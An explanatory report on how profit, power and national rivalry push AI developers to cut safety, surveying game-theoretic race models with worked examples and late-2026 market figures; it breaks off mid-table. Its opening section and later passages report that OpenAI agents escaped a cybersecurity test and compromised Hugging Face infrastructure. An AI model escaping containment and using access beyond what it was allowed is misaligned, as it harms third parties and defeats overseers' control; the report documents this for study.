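# Profit, power and national advantage: how the motives of those who build and run AI can lead to harm

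## Who controls powerful AI, and how their motives can lead to harm

A developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). An operator is an organisation or person that runs a model or a product built on one, such as a hospital, bank or army. Few organisations can pay for the computing equipment needed for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few founders, boards and governments therefore decide how much care goes into these models and what the models do once built. These people want revenue, personal or political power, and advantage over rival countries, and some of these aims conflict with safety.

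Misuse by those in control means that an AI system's developer or operator uses it harmfully or releases it recklessly. It differs from crime by an outsider, such as a stranger who talks a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack, and from malfunction, in which the system does something that nobody in charge wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey from the French Center for AI Safety, groups companies and states that use AI for harm with criminals, puts systems that pursue the wrong goals in a separate class, and treats competitive pressure and corporate indifference as factors that increase every risk. That scheme suits a survey of dangers, but who controls the system matters more in a study of motives, because a company can switch off the safeguards that would stop an outsider.

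Harm caused by developers' motives is hard to separate from malfunction in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not intend this, so the escape was a malfunction. But Business Standard reports that the agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the testers wanted to measure their full ability. Whether OpenAI was also reckless depends on what it knew beforehand, what better containment would have required, and whether haste contributed.

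### Three routes from motive to harm

Of the motives that lead to harm, haste involves the least ill will, because a developer or operator who skips a precaution to save time doesn't want the harm and may not even foresee it. Grey and Segerie describe an older example from financial trading. Firms that profited from speed put trading algorithms into wide use before markets had adequate circuit breakers, the automatic halts that stop a sudden fall, and this contributed to flash crashes.

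In a knowing sale, a company keeps a product on the market after learning that it causes harm. Grey and Segerie give the example of Instagram, which is owned by Meta, a company that also develops AI. They say Meta learned from its internal research that Instagram significantly harmed teenagers' mental health, and that it continued to design features it knew were addictive while publicly denying the evidence. More time for testing would have changed little, since Meta already had the finding.

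In deliberate use, someone in control of an AI system uses it against other people, and it works as intended. American prisons have used AI to monitor inmates' telephone calls, which Grey and Segerie list among notable AI incidents and controversies. A prison governor may well consider this a security measure. Much depends on who authorised the use and who can object, and a rule giving every developer six more months for testing would not address either question.

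### What companies, individuals and states want

A company wants revenue, customers, capital, researchers and computing power, and moving early helps it get most of them. Grey and Segerie write that an early firm can win more customers, has first pick of researchers and data, and may set the standards its rivals must follow. They add that public companies must show investors progress every quarter, while safety work may take months or years to complete.

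Individuals are motivated mainly by personal or political power, but also by wealth and reputation. Anthropic's ownership shows how much can depend on a few people. The L.A. Times reports in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that the company's seven founders keep control and public shareholders have no voice in how it is run. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust that oversees the company if the employees support them. Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can delay a product for safety reasons, but they can also ignore anyone else who wants a delay.

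States want military and economic advantage over one another, and some governments also want closer control of their own people. The White House's plan for AI is titled "Winning the Race". *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, recounts that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, but he holds that democracies can slow only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be enough. People in Washington had no clear answer when asked how large a lead the US would need, and Qian infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better", which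 would mean that a wider lead will not make the US more willing to slow down.

A developer or government can have several motives at once. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, but it also seeks profit, and a firm in that position can say that its revenue pays for safety research. The claim may be true, but it does little to show which motive is driving the firm, because a fast release fits both equally well. Governments may likewise subsidise a developer or buy from it while also pressuring it. When Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted access to its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that The Next Web, in *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, describes as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic fought the label in court and said that billions of dollars in revenue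 were at stake, so its restrictions on use conflicted with its interest in revenue.

### Why two firms that prefer caution may both choose speed

In a race, arriving first is worth much more than arriving second, so each side gains from speed. One developer's haste may also create a shared hazard, a risk that falls on everyone, so the developer bears only part of it. An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects combine.

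Firms A and B share a market worth 12. If they move at the same pace, each gets 6. If one hurries while the other takes care, the first gets 10 and the second gets 2. Each firm that hurries also makes an accident more likely, at an expected cost of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 6, B 6 | A −1, B 7 |
| **A hurries** | A 7, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

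If B takes care, A gets 6 by taking care and 7 by hurrying (10 less 3). If B hurries, A gets −1 by taking care (2 less 3) and 0 by hurrying (6 less its own 3 and B's 3). A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both hurry and get 0, although each would get 6 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both hurrying is its equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

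More generally, let *g* be the market gain from hurrying (4 in the example) and *h* the expected loss that one firm's haste causes to each firm (3 in the example). Hurrying changes a firm's result by *g* − *h*, so a firm gains by hurrying whenever *g* is larger than *h*. If both firms hurry, the market gains cancel and each firm ends up 2*h* worse off than if both had been cautious. The table does not include the public's additional losses from an accident.

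The result depends on the numbers. If *g* falls to 2, both firms take care. They also take care if a hasty firm must bear its rival's loss as well as its own, because it then loses 6 to gain 4. A limit that binds every developer at once would remove the choice. Grey and Segerie describe the opposite, a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its safety testing, the others follow to keep their position, and all end up spending less on safety than they would prefer. They think such races are rare among drug companies, which compete hard but face regulators, lawsuits and wary customers. In the example, those companies would have a large *h*.

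Public statements by the leaders of AI companies fit the comparison with A and B. In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed slowing down in some form, and Business Standard points out that a company that slowed alone could fall behind its competitors. These statements are weak evidence, however, because the leaders risk little by making them, and International Business Times, in *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, observes that their companies went on launching products in October. The launches are weak evidence too, because one of the products was Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic advertised as cheaper to run, and a cheaper model need not advance the frontier.

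The size of *g* is harder to establish. None of the four companies has defined what winning would mean, as International Business Times also notes, and an early commercial lead has not proved permanent. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic started well behind OpenAI in revenue and overtook it. The main argument for a very large *g* is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, so a small lead might grow. OpenAI says that the fully autonomous form is not happening today, though AI already speeds up parts of its research. On present evidence, "race" describes what developers and governments expect better than it describes the current AI market.

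### The field in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in AI, Google is close behind, and Meta and Musk's company (now SpaceXAI) also compete. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, then ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini at 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 on a separate index from Epoch AI, a research institute. Their previous best models scored 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). With margins this thin, a company can lose first place through a short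 delay, and no company holds it for long. High scores also overstate what the models can do at work. Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks from its own office, and neither met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

China's developers include the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American firms against a changing group of dozens in China, so a pact among the American leaders would leave out many capable firms. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds roughly two months, because American developers often keep their best models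 in-house for months before release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported a performance gap of only around 3 percent in October. This need not contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a percentage gap in performance and a lag in months measure different things.

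How much China's AI progress depends on American work also matters for the national motive. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, who make up some of the difference by learning from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates, from scarce data, that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If that is roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the months Sacks cited matter less than he thought.

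Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly and now appears to exceed OpenAI's. It was $41 million in all of 2023 and about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, according to an unnamed person cited by The Straits Times (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). The true difference is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what these two do, according to 80,000 Hours. In November, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). On 3 December its market value was roughly $1.63 trillion (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump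 fades*). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has postponed its own listing until 2027.

Both companies have also made large spending commitments. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9 billion, or about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. A company with such bills has to keep growing, even if its managers are public-spirited. Anthropic is not short of cash for now, though. Mowshowitz finds that it has $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

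Part of the money goes to competitors. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power. Google was among the investors lined up for a private sale of Anthropic's shares. A firm that supplies its rival, or owns part of it, loses less when the rival wins. A and B in the table have no such ties.

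### Would the developer have been more careful otherwise?

A profit-seeking company can cause harm for reasons other than profit. Its staff may misjudge the danger, or sincerely believe that public release is the best way to find faults. The test for all the evidence is therefore whether the same developer would have been more careful without the rival, the revenue or the government client. It might instead have been less careful, since a firm with customers to lose has a reason to test its products.

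According to *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (Homeland Security News Wire), pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result. This claim assumes that Boeing would have acted differently without that pressure, which nobody has been able to observe.

A theorist can work out how a developer would act with and without a rival. If B is removed from the table, A keeps the whole market, gains nothing by hurrying and takes care, but the theorist chose the numbers. An experimenter can observe both situations by giving some players a rival and others none, though the players are volunteers or language models with little to lose. Economists can compare hospitals or airlines under more and less competition, where the stakes are high but the product is not AI. The developers' own records of tests, staffing and promises cover the right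 companies, but they can't show what the same company would have done under different competition. Insiders may know the reasons for a decision, but they also have reasons to describe it kindly or unkindly. Single cases give the most detail about a motive but the least evidence of how common it is. Cases in which a developer held back, as OpenAI did for a time in August 2026, are especially useful because the company slowed down even though the rivals and the revenue were still there.

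## Models in which competition lowers safety

Firms A and B could only hurry or take care. Real developers can choose anything in between, there are more than two of them, and they often have some idea of who is ahead. Several groups of researchers have built models with these features. The models show which conditions make competition dangerous and how much each one matters, but they cannot show how reckless any company is.

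### How much safety a lead can buy

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

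A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. When *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let *D* be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. If the leader picks safety *s*, the runner-up can stay behind and expect (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what this success is worth to the runner-up. It can also overtake, but to make up for its lower capability it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and then it expects almost *s* − *D*. Overtaking pays if

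*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader who chooses a safety level above *D*/*e* gives the runner-up a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the highest level the leader can choose without doing so is the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. A leader with safety of 0.5 would lose to a runner-up with safety just under 0.3, so the leader has to lower its safety, and the runner-up responds in the same way. This stops only when the leader's safety is down to 0.2, because the runner-up would then need safety below zero to win. The risk of disaster is then 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4. The runner-up gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and at most 0.2 by overtaking, so it stays behind, and the risk is 60 percent. Any safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 is an equilibrium in this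 second case if the runner-up stays close enough to win when the leader takes more care. Armstrong and colleagues use the highest level.

To find the average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit *µ*. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, and the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* random draws is 1/(*n* + 1). Expected safety is therefore 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Safety is lower in the larger race because the leader is usually less far ahead, even though the teams are no greedier.

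These figures are poor forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's capability index in late 2026. If that index measured *c*, the lead would be zero and, according to the model, neither company would take any precautions. Both companies test their AI systems before release, so the model leaves out some factors that favour safety.

### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *k* raises its chance of winning by *k*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But if it wins, which has probability 1/*n*, the risk of disaster is *k* higher. The gain offsets the added risk when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.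 If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones.

Their formulas give these expected safety levels when *µ* = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, two teams** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Enmity 1, five teams** | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| **Enmity 0.5, two teams** | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
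| **Enmity 0.5, five teams** | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team takes the largest risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, and a team that knows nothing can't recognise either situation. More knowledge doesn't always mean more danger, however, although the report's summary says it does. At enmity of 0.5, teams that know all the capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The order changes again when capability varies more. With *µ* = 2, enmity of 1 and two teams, the risk of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know everything. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, which means that both teams must be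 weak. When both know everything, even a strong leader takes risks if the other team is close.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers have since learned much more about one another's products from public rankings, but they may still not know who would be first to build a far more powerful system.

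When the limit *µ* is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When *µ* is close to zero, no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for risk-taking. They would also like teams to merge and build trust. However, additional teams lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because they make a weak team less likely to win.

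### Why more firms spend more on speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) explain in an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, that the time each firm needs to reach AGI depends partly on luck. The chance of catastrophe depends on how much the winning firm favoured speed over safety. A catastrophe causes every firm a large loss, and if none occurs, the winner takes the prize.

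If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. A firm's own safety spending makes a difference only if that firm wins. It wins half the time against one equal rival but only one time in ten against nine, and when it loses, whether there is a catastrophe depends on another firm's precautions. The same thing happens among Armstrong's ignorant teams, for whom the penalty for cutting a corner is *k*/*n* and shrinks as *n* grows. A firm in a crowded field also has less influence on who wins and so gains less by hurrying, but this effect is too weak to prevent the shift to speed. AGI therefore arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

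When more than a critical number of firms compete, each keeps racing even though it expects a net loss. In an invented example, ten equal firms compete for a prize worth 100. There is a 20 percent chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, in which case every firm would lose 50, including any that had dropped out. A firm in the race expects to gain 8 from the prize (0.8 × 100 ÷ 10) and lose 10 from the danger (0.2 × 50), for an expected result of −2. If it drops out, it gives up its share of the prize but still faces the danger, so its expected result is −10. Leaving would make sense only if that alone reduced the risk of catastrophe below 4 percent. With fewer than eight firms and the same risk, each would expect a gain, so the critical number in this example is eight.

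These firms could reasonably ask for regulation. If a common rule made all ten spend more on safety and halved the risk to 10 percent, each would expect to gain 4 (0.9 × 10 less 0.1 × 50) instead of losing 2. No firm could achieve this by slowing down alone. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, Bueno de Mesquita said that companies' calls for industry-wide rules need not come from public-minded restraint. The AI leaders who backed a slowdown in September 2026 may therefore have been both sincere and self-interested. But a leading company might also want rules because smaller rivals would struggle to comply with them, and it would make much the same public statements.

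The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of firms. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe, because firms can do more safety work alongside their capability work. Above that number, it raises the risk. When there are few firms, a limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Nobody knows whether the AI market is above or below the critical number, which depends on the sizes of the prize and the loss. Having fewer, richer developers would also be dangerous because they would have more power over everyone else.

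### How unsafe practice spreads

Firms in these models work out their best choice. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead copy whichever competitors are doing well, so a practice can take over an industry without anyone planning it.

The race lasts *W* rounds, and in each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it *v* steps, for example 1.5. Developers share some income from their products in every round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability *p*, and one that plays it half the time runs half that risk. A developer may also be caught playing UNSAFE, and then it earns nothing in that round. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then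 copy their opponent's last move.

When the prize is near and much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*, the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster. Two safe developers split the prize after *W* rounds. Two unsafe ones split it after *W*/*v* rounds, so they earn *v* times as much per round, but only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore earn more from safety if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes. Across one match against each type, a safe developer wins half a prize in total. An unsafe one wins one and a half prizes, *v* times as fast, with probability 1 − *p*. Safe play therefore spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

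With *v* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. If the risk is above 78 percent, safe play spreads. Between the two thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though all the developers would earn more by being safe, as with A and B. With five developers the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because at least one of the five is likely to be unsafe and to win. Below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads and also earns developers more, so Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could reduce welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, and people who would have to live with a disaster might not accept a 30 percent risk of one, even if the developers would.

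When the prize is far away, steady income matters more and safe play does much better. A developer that copies its opponent's last move lets an unsafe rival gain an advantage for only one round. The chance of being caught matters a good deal in this case, while extra speed hardly matters. Developers can also be too cautious for their own profit. If the product income is four times the cost of safety and nobody is ever caught, developers that copy do better against unsafe rivals once *p* exceeds 25 percent, although unsafe play would earn the group more until *p* reached 50 percent. Beliefs about timing may therefore affect safety as much as the technology does. Han and colleagues suspect that talk of a race and how soon it will end could itself change how developers behave.

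Every developer in this game is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the game on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe play became rarer under almost all conditions, but it hardly changed on regular grids, where all developers have the same number of competitors. In the wider AI industry, some developers have far more competitors than others, but the few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so the original game may describe them better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment based on a version of the original game.

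### How much depends on the assumptions

Earlier work had already shown that competition can reduce spending on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the mechanism familiar and focuses on the size of the effect, which depends on the model's assumptions.

In Armstrong's model, the smallest lead is enough to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a small lead only improves a country's chances. The paper finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more, so luck in research may make a race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), in which the winner also depends on chance, argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium.

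The loser may also get part of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the pledge is half the profits, and firms consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A firm with enmity of 1 then behaves as if its enmity were 0.625, and a lead of 0.2 supports safety of 0.32 instead of 0.2. Commercial ties between rivals, such as SpaceXAI's sale of computing power to Anthropic, should lower enmity in a similar way.

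The race may have no single winner. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that several developers might reach advanced AI at about the same time, or that spies and independent discovery might prevent any of them from keeping it to themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that controlling an AGI deals with only one of several catastrophic risks, and that others, such as misuse, remain. These are good reasons to doubt that *e* is close to 1, but a smaller advantage can still be enough to make developers hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are alike. Firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, a possibility that Armstrong's model doesn't include.

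The assumption that safety trades off against speed at a fixed rate is harder to defend. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that a system needs some safety to work in the real world at all. To include this in the model, suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't reduce speed, because nobody would buy the product without it. At enmity of 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then choose safety of 0.5. This helps explain why companies with almost no lead still test their models. But customers pay for the safety they notice, such as a chatbot that gives reliable answers. They had no way to judge how well OpenAI had contained the agents that escaped from its test in July 2026.

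Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whoever caused it. Bova and colleagues note that this need not mean extinction, since an accident that led governments to ban the technology would have the same effect on the firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster that would hit every player doesn't deter any of them from deploying first, because each faces the risk whether or not it does so. This is convincing only if the danger is about the same whoever wins. In Armstrong's model the danger depends on the winner's own precautions, so the leader takes as much care as it can without losing its lead. Han and colleagues modelled both disasters that hit only the developer responsible and disasters that hit everyone. When the prize is near, their thresholds are the same in both cases, because a safe developer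 that has lost the race has little left to lose.

An enmity of 1 is also a strange assumption if a disaster would kill everyone, because people who expect to die in it should prefer almost any rival's safe success. With *µ* = 1 and capabilities known to all, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 reduces the risk in Armstrong's model from 67 to 10 percent with two teams and from 83 to 22 percent with five. The most alarming results therefore require leaders who would find a competitor's success about as bad as a catastrophe. It is hard to believe that most company executives feel this way, but less hard to believe it of governments. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita note that countries have an additional motive to hurry, which is to stop a rival from winning, so enmity is probably higher between the American and Chinese governments than between two companies in San Francisco.

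## Models in which rivals restrain themselves

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level only once. Real developers can speed up or slow down at any time, and they watch one another's releases. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled a race with these features and found that two firms interested only in profit can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace without government intervention.

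### A race without a finishing line

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and their capability grows at that speed. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which stands for the capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. A firm's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold at full speed, and at the same rate at speed *g*. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the risk rises with the gap between the two. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

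Until then, a firm with capability *A*<sub>i</sub> and a rival with capability *A*<sub>j</sub> earns profit at the rate exp(*aA*<sub>i</sub> − *bA*<sub>j</sub>), where *a* is larger than *b*. The example here uses the invented values *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.4, with time measured in years. A year at full speed raises a firm's profit by 65 percent if its rival makes no progress. If only the rival advances at full speed, the firm's profit falls by 18 percent. If both race, both earn 35 percent more after a year, so unlike A and B they are not competing for a fixed market.

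Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) and there is no risk. If both race, profits grow at *a* − *b*, but each year brings a risk *λ* of losing everything. For a firm that maximises expected profit, this risk has the same effect as growth that is lower by *λ*. Pacing is therefore at least as profitable as racing if

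*g*(*a* − *b*) ≥ (*a* − *b*) − *λ*, which simplifies to *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

In the example, the condition is *λ* ≥ 0.18 per year, or roughly a 16 percent chance of disaster in the first year. The actual risk grows as the frontier moves away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing just as valuable to the firms as it is under the rising risk.

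### When firms race and when they pace

If the effective hazard is below 0.18, the firms race. A firm that races from the threshold earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, so neither firm would keep a promise to pace forever.

A leader needs a stronger reason to slow down if its rival keeps racing. By slowing to *g*, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth without the offsetting benefit of a slower rival. Slowing is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.30 in the example. Above that level, pacing is an equilibrium of the main model and constant racing no longer is.

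Between 0.18 and 0.30, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Still, a firm that wrongly trusts its rival may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, which uses other values, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then races again ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

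When pacing works, the leading firm waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep to the safety threshold. If the frontier is already too far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall from 0.18 and 0.30 to 0.03 and 0.05.

This should not reassure the public much. The firms in the example race at an effective hazard of 0.17, and if that risk were constant, the probability of a disaster within five years would be 57 percent. The firms weigh only their own lost profits. In the model, they also know exactly where the safety threshold lies, unlike real developers, and safety research advances at the same rate however little they spend on it.

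Fear of disaster restrains these firms because slowing the frontier reduces the risk. It has no such effect in a model by Tan (2025), summarised in Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), because the expected loss from disaster is the same for the firm that moves first and the firm that follows. Suppose the prize is 30, moving first costs 10, and the leader gets 80 percent of the prize. The technology is safe with probability 0.8, and each firm loses 100 in a disaster. The leader expects −10.8 (0.8 × 24 − 20 − 10) and the follower expects −15.2 (0.8 × 6 − 20). Both expect to lose, but each would rather lead. The size of the expected loss from disaster, here 20, doesn't affect that preference because both firms bear it equally. A developer is in this position if it believes its rival will soon release an equally dangerous system anyway. If it is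 well ahead, or its rival would also stop, it is closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### What a rival cannot see

To allow for models that developers keep in-house, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and releasing it. Until release, the model earns no profit, creates no risk and stays hidden from the rival. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. The rival will race in response, but the lead remains.

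Suppose the firms in the example discount future profits at a rate of 0.4 per year and the risk above the threshold is constant. If the risk is 0.19, just above the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh's formula shows that pacing survives a lag of up to about four months. At 0.25 it survives a lag of almost three years. From 0.30 upwards it can survive any lag, although joint racing is also possible once there is a lag. Secrecy of a few months therefore matters most when the risk is only just high enough to sustain pacing.

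Firms may gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased AI systems. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator in a company to follow its internal research, such as someone from METR, which tests frontier models. The version of their model that includes a lag assumes that an AI system is harmless until release, but the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems escaped during a test.

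In the Armstrong model, more information usually makes the race more dangerous, because teams learn that a rival is close before they make their only decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rival has been doing while they can still respond, so a firm has less to gain from breaking an agreement if it expects its rival to notice. A single disclosure could have both effects. For example, a report on an unreleased model might show that its developer had kept to the agreed pace and that its lead was small.

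Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the race remains. Rivals' threat to race later deters a firm only if racing later could still hurt it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the race never ends, but a company that expected to build AGI within months and then be too far ahead to catch would have little reason to fear its rivals' response.

### The prize and the shared hazard

A race can be too fast because each firm wants the prize or because each ignores the danger it creates for others. The economist Li Gan tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three firms go through a "takeoff", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research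 gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Finishing the takeoff earlier improves a firm's chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any firm destroys what all three stand to gain.

Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce the total hazard before a firm will accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the firms' joint payoff, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which only compensates the firms for receiving their profits later. A firm that chooses alone ignores the two-thirds of the expected damage that falls on its rivals, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. The chance of winning the prize raises the requirement by another 7.5 points. A racing firm therefore rejects any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month, 33 times the figure under the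 common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three firms race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
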